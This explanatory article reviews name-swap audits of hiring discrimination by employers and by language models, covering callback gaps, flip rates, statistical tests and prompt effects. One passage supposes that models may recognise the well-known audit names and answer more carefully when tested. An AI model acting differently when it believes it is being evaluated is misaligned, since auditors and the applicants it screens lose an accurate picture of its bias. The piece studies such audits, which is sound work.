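# Name-based discrimination by language model agents in hiring, lending and services

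## How name-swap experiments measure discrimination

Name-based discrimination occurs when a decision about a person depends on the ethnicity, religion or sex that their name suggests. Researchers have looked for it among employers and landlords for about fifty years. They now also look for it in large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and respond to written instructions, because organisations have begun to use these models to screen job applicants, assess loans, triage patients and rank requests for help. The standard test, the name-swap experiment, is used on models with only a few changes, but those changes affect how to interpret the results.

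Suppose a researcher sends an employer two otherwise identical applications for a cashier job, one under the name Emily Larson and one under the name Lakisha Washington, and the employer calls only Emily. That one pair shows very little, since the manager may have filled the vacancy in between or read the second application when tired. If the order of the names is random, such accidents average out over thousands of pairs, and any remaining difference is an effect of the name. The experiment doesn't show why the name matters. A manager may dislike Black applicants, hold a belief about their average productivity, or take the name as a sign of social class or foreign origin. The experiment also ends at the first call, so it can't show who would have got the job.

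Researchers call this a correspondence study, and the two versions of the application a matched pair. A pair is discordant if its two versions receive different decisions. The callback gap is the percentage-point difference in the rate of positive decisions between the two groups of names. Terms such as "Black-coded" and "white-coded" describe what a name is likely to suggest to a reader, not anyone's identity, and in most of these experiments the applicants are fictional.

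### What the experiments on employers found

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan set the pattern for name-swap experiments in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, using nine distinctive first names for each combination of race and sex, taken from Massachusetts birth records of the 1970s. Résumés with white-coded names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-coded names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) put the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, with callback rates of about 9.7 percent for white-coded names and 6.5 percent for Black-coded names.

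Experiments that draw their vacancies from newspaper ads can estimate average discrimination, but they show little about any one employer. To study individual employers, Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), chose 108 large US companies that together employed about 15 million people. In five waves from October 2019 to April 2021, they applied through the companies' own hiring websites to up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different county. They sent each vacancy up to eight applications in four pairs, with a day or two between pairs. In each pair, they randomly gave one applicant a Black-coded name and the other a white-coded name. They counted a first name as distinctive if more than 90 percent of the people who have it belong to one group. They then recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant by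 phone, email or text message within 30 days.

Identical résumés would have looked suspicious, so software drew each applicant's schools, past jobs and page layout at random, independently of the name. The two résumés in a pair therefore differed, but the résumés were alike on average over 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs.

Employers contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with white-coded names and 23.0 percent of those with Black-coded names. After adjustment for region, timing and other résumé details, the gap was 2.05 percentage points in favour of white-coded names, or 9 percent of the Black-coded rate.

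Some later papers give the gap as 1.6 points instead. Gao and colleagues, for example, describe this as the gap that remains after adjusting for employer and occupation, but none of the ten tables in the original article contains such an estimate. Where Kline and colleagues separate the influence of the firm from that of the job title, they report a mean gap of 1.96 points. The original article does give 1.6 as the gap for a baseline applicant (a man under 40 with no associate degree and no club or pronouns on the résumé) and as an average across firms from one of the statistical models in the appendix. The gap for the experiment as a whole is 2.1 points.

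The average also hides wide variation between firms. Across the 108 firms, the racial gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap, and the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for 46 percent of the contacts that Black-coded applicants lost. A follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), graded 97 of the firms and named them. The average gap was 24 percent among firms with the worst grade and 3 percent among those with the best. The average would hide sex discrimination entirely, because men and women heard back equally often overall. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across firms.

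Employers may be responding to something in a name other than race. Kline and colleagues tested whether some first names did better than others within the same race and sex group, and detected no difference. This supports the view that the names worked mainly as signals of race and sex. It does not rule out an effect of something most names in a group share, such as an association with lower income.

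In the most recent large study of this kind, *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements across the United States. The fieldwork took place in 2016 and 2017, so the experiment on the 108 firms has newer data than this one. The study adds a comparison between kinds of work. The callback rate for Black men was 5.1 percentage points lower than for white men in management jobs and 1.7 points lower in office and administrative support. A Black man had to send about seven applications for management jobs to get as many callbacks as a white man got from five.

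Their explanation is that recruiters have more discretion in judging some qualities than others. A recruiter can check a certificate or a test score but has to use judgement to assess "leadership potential", and assumptions about groups can influence that judgement. To test this, they added randomly chosen credentials to some résumés. In jobs with little discretion, an internship in sales narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and a set of programming and data skills narrowed it by 3.7. In jobs with much discretion, the same credentials made no difference to the gap. Because the jobs were not randomly assigned, the contrast between the two kinds of job may have other causes as well. Still, it gives a reason to expect that a gap measured for one occupation will not hold for another.

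For comparisons with models, the human baseline in the United States is a gap of around two percentage points in favour of white-coded names for entry-level jobs at very large employers. The gap is clearly larger in some firms and occupations. This baseline describes hiring between 2016 and 2021, and it is not purely human, because 83 of the 108 firms ran their hiring websites through outside providers, some of which advertise automated screening. The gaps differed little between providers, so the software is unlikely to explain the differences between firms.

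### Points and percent

The gap in the 2004 experiment can be expressed as 3.2 percentage points or as 50 percent. The percentage depends on how often applicants receive callbacks overall. Two other US experiments that Kline and colleagues cite for comparison illustrate this (Nunley and colleagues, 2015; Agan and Starr, 2018). All four gaps below favour white-coded names.

| Experiment | Gap in points | Rate for Black-coded names | Gap as a share of that rate |
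|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 3.2 | 6.5% | about 50% |
| Nunley and colleagues | 2.6 | about 15% | 17% |
| Agan and Starr | 2.4 | about 10% | 23% |
| Kline and colleagues | 2.1 | 23.0% | 9% |

The largest gap is about one and a half times the smallest when measured in percentage points, but more than five times the smallest when measured in percent. Much of the apparent progress between 2004 and 2021 comes from the higher overall contact rate in the later experiment, which the figures "50 percent" and "9 percent" don't show on their own.

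The size of a percentage gap also depends on which rate is used as the base. If white-coded names receive 50 percent more callbacks than Black-coded names, Black-coded names receive 33 percent fewer than white-coded names. The choice matters more when a screener accepts nearly everyone. Suppose a model advances 95 percent of one group and 92 percent of another. The gap is 3 points, or about 3 percent of the lower rate, but the second group receives 60 percent more rejections (8 in every 100 instead of 5). The gap in points shows how many people lose an opportunity and the percentage gap shows how much harder one group has to search, but readers need the base rate to interpret either one.

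### What changes when the decision-maker is a model

Replacing the recruiter with a language model removes most of the practical limits of a field experiment, which takes months, needs working phone numbers and plausible addresses, and can approach each vacancy only a few times before someone notices. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for about 6,000 real job postings. When each application is sent in a separate call, the first can't affect the model's response to the second. The two can therefore be identical except for the name, which makes the comparison cleaner than any field experiment on employers.

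With true copies, all the information lies in the discordant pairs. Say that a model judges 1,000 pairs. In 30 of them it accepts only the white-coded version, in 10 only the Black-coded version, and in the rest it treats both alike. The callback gap is (30 − 10) / 1,000, or 2 points in favour of white-coded names. The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the name changed the decision in either direction, is (30 + 10) / 1,000, or 4 percent. To judge whether a 30-to-10 split could be luck, Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test, which compares the two counts, *b* and *c*:

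χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here the result is 19² / 40, or about 9. If the name had no systematic effect, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance roughly three times in a thousand. If the counts were instead 200 and 200, the gap would be zero and the test would detect nothing, even though 40 percent of the pairs had flipped.

Not every flip is an effect of the name, however. A language model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, so it can accept an application at nine o'clock and reject the identical application a minute later. Auditors therefore need the noise floor, the variation that appears when they submit exactly the same input again and again, before they can interpret a flip rate. Many reduce the noise by setting the "temperature", which controls the randomness of the draw, to zero. The model then always picks the likeliest word. (Commercial services can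 still return different answers to identical calls at this setting, for technical reasons to do with how they process many requests at once.)

Setting the temperature to zero makes results repeatable, but it can also distort the measured difference between names, because the model always gives its most likely answer. If the probability of a "yes" is 51 percent under one name and 49 percent under the other, the model accepts the first application and rejects the second every time. If the probabilities are 95 and 70 percent, it accepts both, and the experiment misses a much larger difference.

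The prompt, or instruction to the model, is also part of the experiment. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as an HR hiring manager, gave it one job posting and one candidate profile, and required a one-word answer, "yes" or "no". In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues instead had eight models available in early 2024 summarise each candidate in prose and then give a hiring score from 1 to 5. They used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, with résumés and interview transcripts, and changed pronouns and titles along with the names. Most of the models scored Black-, Hispanic- and Asian-coded candidates moderately higher than white-coded ones, and women higher than men.

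Gaebler and colleagues then varied the set-up for one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt, dropped the summary, withheld the interviews, moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia and added a reminder of anti-discrimination rules. The general pattern held in every variation. That is reassuring for this task and this model, which is now old, but the result may not hold elsewhere. They point to other studies from the same period that found disparities in the opposite direction, and conclude that each use of a model needs its own audit.

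Researchers can ask a model which race and sex an application suggests, a check that employers do not permit. Gaebler and colleagues did this, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time. The exceptions came mainly from weaker models that refused or gave no usable answer.

Models may also be better than people at recognizing the test. To avoid detection, Kline and colleagues varied the look of the résumés and never used the same full name twice at one firm. Gao and colleagues drew their names from the published lists of the earlier experiments, and the models were very probably trained on text about those experiments. A model that associates "Lakisha" and "Jamal" with research on discrimination might answer more carefully than it would for an ordinary applicant. The risk is greatest in a transparent audit, which shows the model candidates who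 differ only in name. A disguised audit makes the test harder to recognize by hiding the comparison among applications that also differ in other ways, but those differences make each comparison noisier.

In most audits, the researcher records the model's "yes" or score, and the answer has no further effect. In a company's workflow, the effect of the same answer depends on the rules for using it. If a recruiter reads only the 20 best-scored applications, a tenth of a point can determine whether the recruiter reads the application in 21st place, but it makes no difference to the one in third.

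A language model is an agent when its output is itself an action or decision in hiring, lending or services. Some agents take several steps, such as searching a database, comparing candidates, drawing up a shortlist and sending the invitations, and the name can affect each step. If applicants with Black-coded names pass each of three steps at 95 percent of the rate for applicants with white-coded names, they pass all three at about 86 percent of that group's rate (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A fixed rule or a human reviewer along the way could also shrink the difference. A result for single answers therefore cannot be assumed to hold for an agent without a separate test.

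### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and a name swap can detect only disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or religion. European law calls this direct discrimination. Kline and colleagues explain that an employer who lets an applicant's perceived race influence the decision to call has engaged in disparate treatment, whatever the motive. Whether an experiment with invented applicants would be enough to win a case is a separate question.

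Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a neutral rule that lacks an adequate justification. European law calls it indirect discrimination. The rule need not mention the protected characteristic, and the person applying it need not know who belongs to which group.

The four-fifths rule is a rough US screening test for such harm. It flags a group whose selection rate is less than 80 percent of that of the group with the highest rate. A flag is a reason to look more closely, but does not settle whether anyone broke the law.

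A screening program might delete every name and then advance all applicants with three years of unbroken employment. A correspondence study would find no gap, because changing the name could not change the result. But if 60 percent of applicants from group A and 42 percent from group B meet the condition, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.70, which is below the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Whether the process is unlawful would then depend on whether the job requires three years of unbroken employment.

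A firm can also discriminate by name, consistently and nationwide, and still pass the four-fifths test. In the experiment on the 108 firms, the contact rate was 23.0 percent for Black-coded names and 25.1 percent for white-coded names, a ratio of about 0.92, which is above the test's threshold of 0.8. Even an employer that contacted applicants with white-coded names 24 percent more often would pass, with a ratio of 0.81. Of the two best-known field experiments, only the one from 2004 found a ratio below the threshold, at about 0.67.

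The ratio also depends on the cutoff. When Gaebler and colleagues applied GPT-3.5 to the original Texas applications, with the real names left in, Black and Hispanic applicants received the top score of 5 more often than white applicants did. White applicants more often scored 4 or higher, and the groups scored 3 or higher at nearly the same rate. The estimates were imprecise, and real groups of applicants may differ in experience, so none of these ratios shows bias on its own. Removing names and pronouns hardly changed the ratios, and the models could still infer race and sex quite accurately from the rest of the file.

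## Résumé screening: fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues ran the employers' experiment on fourteen language models from eight developers and published the results in June 2026. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, favoured white-coded names by 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues had found among large US employers. None of the thirteen later models detectably favoured white-coded names, and nine favoured Black-coded names by a statistically significant margin. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal in the direction of bias across model generations. The individual measurements are precise, but the reversal is harder to establish because other researchers who tested GPT-3.5 earlier did not always find that it favoured white-coded names.

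### One word per application

Gao and colleagues used job postings from Revelio Labs, a company that collects online job advertisements. The postings matched the mix of firms in the experiment on 108 employers. The researchers kept 6,006 postings with junior-sounding titles such as "analyst" or "coordinator" and built four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. They assembled each candidate's schools, grades, past employers and job titles from reference databases for the area and industry. The two candidates in a pair had the same record, age and sex.

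Every model ran at temperature zero with the same instructions and answered "yes" or "no". Each received the candidate's details as labelled fields, not as a written résumé. The only information about the job was the employer, the title, the place and the date of the advertisement. There was no list of requirements, so a "no" may reflect little more than a guess at what the employer wanted.

The table gives each gap in percentage points and the group it favours. The flip rates are calculated from the published counts of discordant pairs. An asterisk marks a gap whose 95 percent confidence interval includes zero.

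| Model | Release | Callback rate (race test) | Race gap | Flip rate (race test) | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 white | 5.8% | 1.92 men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | 0.35 Black* | 9.5% | 5.80 women |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | 0.61 Black | 3.8% | 1.85 women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | 3.01 Black | 15.2% | 0.84 women |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | 0.16 Black* | 3.7% | 0.53 women |
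| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | 0.37 Black | 8.1% | 0.03 women* |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | 0.16 Black* | 11.7% | 0.68 women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | 1.04 Black | 9.2% | 2.12 women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | 0.70 Black | 4.1% | 0.41 women |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | 0.40 Black | 6.9% | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | 1.04 Black | 5.6% | 0.63 women |
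| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | 0.14 Black* | 7.4% | 0.11 men* |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | 0.67 Black | 2.3% | 0.18 women |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | 1.60 Black | 5.9% | 0.67 women |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early.)

Most of the later gaps are small, with a median of 0.61 points in favour of Black-coded names. That is less than a third of the employers' gap, which favoured white-coded names. The results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models at once, which leaves seven models with a clear preference for Black-coded names. The interval for GPT-5.4-mini runs from 0.48 points in favour of Black-coded names to 0.21 points in favour of white-coded names, so a gap of half a point or more in either direction is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

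### The calculation for GPT-3.5-turbo

Each pair has four possible outcomes. Let *a* be the number of pairs in which the model accepts both versions, *b* the number in which it accepts only the white-coded one, *c* the number in which it accepts only the Black-coded one, and *d* the number in which it rejects both. The model accepts *a* + *b* white-coded applications and *a* + *c* Black-coded ones, a difference of *b* − *c*. Pairs with matching decisions do not affect this difference.

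For GPT-3.5-turbo, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

The matching pairs still count in the denominator, since they show how rarely the name made any difference, but McNemar's test leaves them out. If the name had no systematic effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall either way, like the toss of a coin. In 1,396 tosses one expects 698 heads, give or take about 19 (the standard deviation). GPT-3.5-turbo produced 953, more than 13 standard deviations above that. The test puts the same comparison into one number:

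χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 counts as significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The coin-toss argument holds only if the pairs are independent, but four pairs share each posting. If a model treats names differently only at certain firms, its discordant pairs will cluster there, and the test will overstate the evidence. Gao and colleagues therefore resampled whole postings with replacement 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The resulting interval for GPT-3.5-turbo runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points, about as wide as it would be for independent pairs.

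### Base rates and flips

GPT-3.5-turbo reproduces the gap from the field experiments, as Gao and colleagues write, but only in percentage points. The model accepted 91 percent of applications, whereas the employers contacted about a quarter of applicants. A gap of 2.1 points is therefore 9 percent of the employers' contact rate for Black-coded applicants, but a little over 2 percent of the model's acceptance rate for them. The model's relative gap is larger than the employers' when measured in rejections. The model rejected about 10 percent of Black-coded applications and 8 percent of white-coded ones, so it rejected Black-coded applications roughly a quarter more often. Employers failed to contact Black-coded applicants only about 3 percent more often than white-coded ones.

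The flip rates vary more than the gaps. GPT-oss-120b accepted only the white-coded version in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-coded version in 1,421. Its gap is indistinguishable from zero, yet in about three-fifths of the pairs where it accepted at least one version, it rejected the other. Some of these flips are probably noise, but Gao and colleagues treat answers at temperature zero as fixed and report no repeat runs, so their data cannot show how much. GPT-oss-120b also accepted 13 percent of applications in the race test and 45 percent in the sex test, although both used the same postings and method of building candidates. Something other than the names must have changed between the two runs, but Gao and colleagues do not say what.

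Hiring decisions that flip in both directions when the name changes can still harm applicants. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly one million résumé summaries that four models wrote under different names. The facts in the summaries hardly changed with the name, but the evaluative language varied, mostly in the most extreme cases. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, the names made those decisions unstable in both directions but gave no group a steady advantage. An audit that reports only the average gap between groups could miss this instability.

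In the test for sex bias, which used 48,048 pairs per model, GPT-3.5-turbo was again the exception, favouring men. Of the other twelve models, ten favoured women and two showed no detectable gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, 5.80 points in favour of women. Because it accepted only a quarter of applications, men's selection rate was about 79 percent of women's, just under the four-fifths rule's threshold. No other gap in the table comes near it.

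Other tests also find that models prefer to hire women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an evaluation by Rozado of 22 models across 70 professions in which nearly all favoured female candidates. Salary estimates, however, favoured men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions, and every model estimated 1.0 to 2.8 percent more for the male versions. One of the five, GPT-4o-mini, favoured women by 1.85 points in the callback test. The versions differed in pronouns and descriptive adjectives as well as names, and the adjectives explain part of the gap. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for a given résumé, models were more likely to hire a woman but recommended lower pay for her.

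### Earlier tests of GPT-3.5

Five studies from 2024 and 2025 are often set against one another because their results conflict. All five included GPT-3.5, so they show how one model behaved in different tasks. (OpenAI revised GPT-3.5 several times, so the versions may not be identical.)

An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to write an email telling a job applicant the outcome of their application. The prompt didn't give the outcome, so the model had to choose one. They combined 300 first names with 820 prompt templates, collected over 2 million emails and used a text classifier to sort them into acceptances and rejections. The gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates among six groups (three ethnicities, two sexes) ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points across the models, and men with Hispanic-coded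 names had the lowest rate in three of the five. GPT-3.5 accepted white-coded names about 0.4 points more often than Black-coded ones, a fifth of the gap that Gao and colleagues later measured.

Small changes in the prompt's wording could change these results substantially. When the prompt described the applicant as "somewhat qualified", the small model Mistral-7b accepted 53 percent of white-coded men and 43 percent of white-coded women. When the prompt left out qualifications, the model accepted a slightly higher share of the women than of the men.

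*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) found a much stronger preference for white-coded names. Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B a list of names and asked which person to hire. The prompt described the candidates as similar in education and experience, with no further details. When each list had one white-, Black-, Hispanic- and Asian-coded name, GPT-3.5 chose the white-coded name most often in 35 of 40 occupations for female names and in 30 for male names. When the list included both sexes, it chose white-coded women most often in 28 occupations. Even a slight preference can decide a forced choice, so these counts don't show how much a name would matter next to a real work history. The study also asked for salary recommendations for candidates with short biographies. These differed by up to 5 percent between groups with identical biographies and were usually lower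 for women than for men.

*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) tested whether models' advice changed with the name of the person it concerned. Its 42 prompts asked, for example, how much to offer a named person for a used bicycle, how likely a named player was to win a chess match, or what starting salary to offer a new lawyer. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times with each of 40 names on GPT-4, for 168,000 answers, and repeated the test on five other models, including GPT-3.5. The answers mostly favoured white-coded and male names, and were least favourable to names associated with Black women. Basketball was an exception, with GPT-4 favouring Black-coded players. Most of the differences disappeared when the prompt contained a relevant number, such as the bicycle's list price. These results may therefore have little bearing on résumé screening, where the model has a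 full application to work from.

In Gaebler and colleagues' study of Texas teaching applications, GPT-3.5 scored Black-, Hispanic- and Asian-coded candidates higher than white-coded ones, although the same model favoured white-coded names in the yes-or-no test. The differences in scores were modest, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation.

In the largest of the five studies by number of résumés, Black women scored higher than white men, but Black men scored lower. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. They drew work history, education, skills and name at random instead of using matched pairs, and relied on the large sample to even out differences between résumés. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women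 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

Differences of that size matter only near a cutoff. If an employer advanced everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35 percent of the résumés would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than comparable white men, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

Most of the racial difference in these scores disappears when men and women are combined. Black-coded names score only 0.07 points lower than white-coded ones, because the advantage of Black women over white women offsets part of the penalty for Black men. Gao and colleagues report one race gap per model for both sexes together, so a model with a gap near zero in their table could still treat Black men worse than white men and Black women better than white women.

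Six research teams tested GPT-3.5 and got different results. The model favoured white-coded names when it answered yes or no, picked from a list or gave advice. It barely distinguished Black- from white-coded names in emails, and it favoured Black-coded names among teachers. When it scored résumés for entry-level jobs, it treated Black men and Black women differently. The form of the question may explain much of this variation, but the studies also differ in names, occupations and the amount of information about each candidate.

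### Has the bias reversed?

The claim of a reversal holds only if typical models favoured white-coded names in 2023 and typical later models don't. Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so they can't tell whether its results were typical of that year or peculiar to that model. GPT-3.5-turbo was also unusual in accepting 91 percent of applications, while no other model in the race test accepted more than 78 percent.

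Other studies found exceptions both before and after the supposed turning point. Six of the eight models that Gaebler and colleagues tested date from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the general pattern was a modest preference for minority candidates. When An, Huang and colleagues published their study in 2025, they added four models from 2024 (Llama 3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash). VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that all five models favoured women and most scored Black men below white men, so at least some models released after the supposed reversal still penalised Black men.

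Gao and colleagues also suggest that models first overshot and then moved towards neutrality as training methods matured. This rests mainly on three OpenAI models. The first favoured white-coded names by 2.12 points, the second favoured Black-coded names by 0.61, and the third had no detectable gap. The rest of the table doesn't fit this pattern. GLM-5.1, the newest model, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names. The gaps of two Llama models released four months apart differ by almost three points, and Gao and colleagues suggest that size may matter, since one model has about nine times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) as the other.

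The test conditions further limit the result. Gao and colleagues turned off GPT-5.4-mini's option to reason step by step before answering. An employer might leave it on, and this experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would widen, close or reverse the gap. Many of the other models are also the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. A firm may well use these to screen thousands of applications, but they may not behave like the flagship models.

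The test also differs from real hiring because the invented profiles are short and tidy, with no cover letter, interview or job description. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which realistic context produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, four times the largest race gap here. If later models are better at recognising names from published experiments, some of the change since 2023 could be a change in how models respond to tests.

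The table supports a narrower claim, that under one fixed prompt, none of thirteen models released between March 2024 and April 2026 shared GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white-coded names. An employer that replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with one of them, and changed nothing else, would have favoured different applicants.

### Post-training as the proposed cause

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. In post-training, also called alignment, developers use selected examples and feedback to make it follow instructions and behave as they want. Gao and colleagues propose that early models reproduced a preference for white applicants from their pre-training text and that later post-training pushed them the other way. They didn't test this explanation or compare any base models.

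The paper cites a correlation between race and sex gaps across models as evidence for a common cause. In its published figures, that correlation is only about 0.3, and it falls close to zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest preference for women and no detectable race gap, while Llama-3.1-8B has the largest race gap and only a moderate preference for women.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested the effect of post-training directly by comparing ten base models with their post-trained versions, as part of a study of 29 models and 177 occupations. Post-training raised the advantage of Black candidates over identical white candidates about fivefold, from roughly 2 percent more selections to 10 percent. Women's advantage grew by a similar factor. In the full study, all but two of the post-trained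 models favoured Black candidates.

This supports half of the hypothesis. Post-training did increase the preference for Black candidates, but the base models already slightly favored them, so post-training did not reverse a preference for white candidates. However, qualifications also had almost no effect on the base models' answers, so their small racial differences may partly reflect answers that had little to do with the candidate. Wang and colleagues also stated each candidate's race outright, and a model may respond differently to the word "Black" than to a name.

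In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) used the same names that Kline and colleagues had sent to employers. They had ten open models from 2025 or later, each in a base and a post-trained version, choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They varied the name and graduation year of one candidate and ran each comparison 20 times, reversing the order of the candidates in half the runs. They emphasise that post-training lowered the callback rate of applicants over 45 by 3.6 points relative to those under 35, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten models.

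Whether models share a bias matters because employers differ widely in how they discriminate, so an applicant whom one firm rejects may succeed at the next. Bone and colleagues also found that post-trained models agreed with one another much more than base models did, apparently because they judged skills and education in similar ways. The share of candidates consistently rejected was 5.6 percent among base models and 17.3 percent among post-trained models. Among the post-trained models, it ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent between demographic groups, a gap that Bone and colleagues attribute mainly to age.

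### Later replications

The later tests give less reason to expect a steady racial gap in either direction. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, published in November 2026, racial differences in estimated salary were less consistent across models than the difference between men and women. Four of the five models were either small open models or from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o generations, so this was mostly a retest of older or weaker models. Keita and colleagues also added memberships and languages to the names, so their test was broader than a name swap.

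Vohra and Ravikiran tested names alone in a replication covering hiring, lending and medical triage. They preregistered the study, fixing the comparisons before seeing the data. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

A null result like this does not rule out the small gaps in the table. If a model had a true gap of 0.61 points, the median of the later models, and a flip rate of 6 percent, an auditor would need about 12,000 matched pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap in a single test, and roughly twice as many after a strict correction for 36 tests. Gao and colleagues had 24,024 pairs for each model. A much smaller audit could miss most of the gaps they found, though it would probably detect one as large as Llama-3.1-8B's.

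## Realistic job applications, unstated reasons and attempted fixes

Gao and colleagues gave models a short profile and almost no information about the job. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used prompts closer to what a company might write. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the average race gap was 2 points or less in every model. When they kept the instruction but added the employer's name and location and a description of its culture, the gap rose to as much as 12 points in favour of Black-coded candidates. Women also gained an advantage over men, though it was usually smaller.

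### What company details changed

Karvonen and Marks used 120 real résumés of IT workers, leaving out nine very long ones in most runs. They gave the model each résumé under Black-coded and white-coded male and female names, with matching pronouns and email addresses. The model acted as a "candidate screening agent" and answered yes or no on whether the company should interview the person. The realistic prompt described mid-level IT openings at Meta in three West Coast cities and included a long extract from the company's careers page.

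Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a three-paragraph statement on fairness. The table shows averages across the four instructions, calculated from the published interview rates. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Race gap, simple prompt | Race gap, Meta's details | Sex gap, Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 Black | 11.6 Black | 6.8 women |
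| Gemma-3 12B | 0.7 white | 10.3 Black | 2.6 women |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 Black | 8.9 Black | 4.9 women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 Black | 8.4 Black | 2.6 women |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 Black | 6.6 Black | 6.1 women |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 Black | 3.8 Black | 2.0 women |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 Black | 2.1 Black | 0.3 women |

Each run had only about 220 to 240 matched pairs for race, roughly a hundredth as many as Gao and colleagues used. That is enough to detect a gap of 10 points but not one of half a point. The published error bars also treat the four runs as independent although they use the same résumés, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The direction is still hard to dismiss because it was the same for all seven models.

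Karvonen and Marks then had three models write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering. With Meta's details in the prompt, they describe the race gap as gone, though their own figures for GPT-4o still show nearly 4 points in favour of Black-coded candidates. A further instruction brought the gap back. It told the model that more than 200 people had applied for 10 interviews and that only the top tenth should pass. The average race gap was then 4.6 points for GPT-4o, 7.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all in favour of Black-coded candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for Claude Sonnet 4, which rejected almost everyone under this instruction.)

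With the top-tenth rule and one of the four anti-bias instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6 percent of Black-coded candidates and 6.3 percent of white-coded ones. The gap was only about 6 points, but it made Black-coded candidates twice as likely to get an interview.

The added details may have widened the gaps partly by making the models stricter. Mistral accepted 87 percent of applications with the simple prompt and 40 percent with Meta's details. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few applications are close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision. The runs with written reasoning fit this explanation. Gemini accepted about 87 percent of applications with almost no race gap. When told to accept only the top tenth, it accepted about 47 percent, with a gap of 7.4 points. But strictness can't be the whole explanation, because most of Gao and colleagues' models accepted around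 half of all applications and still had race gaps of about a point or less.

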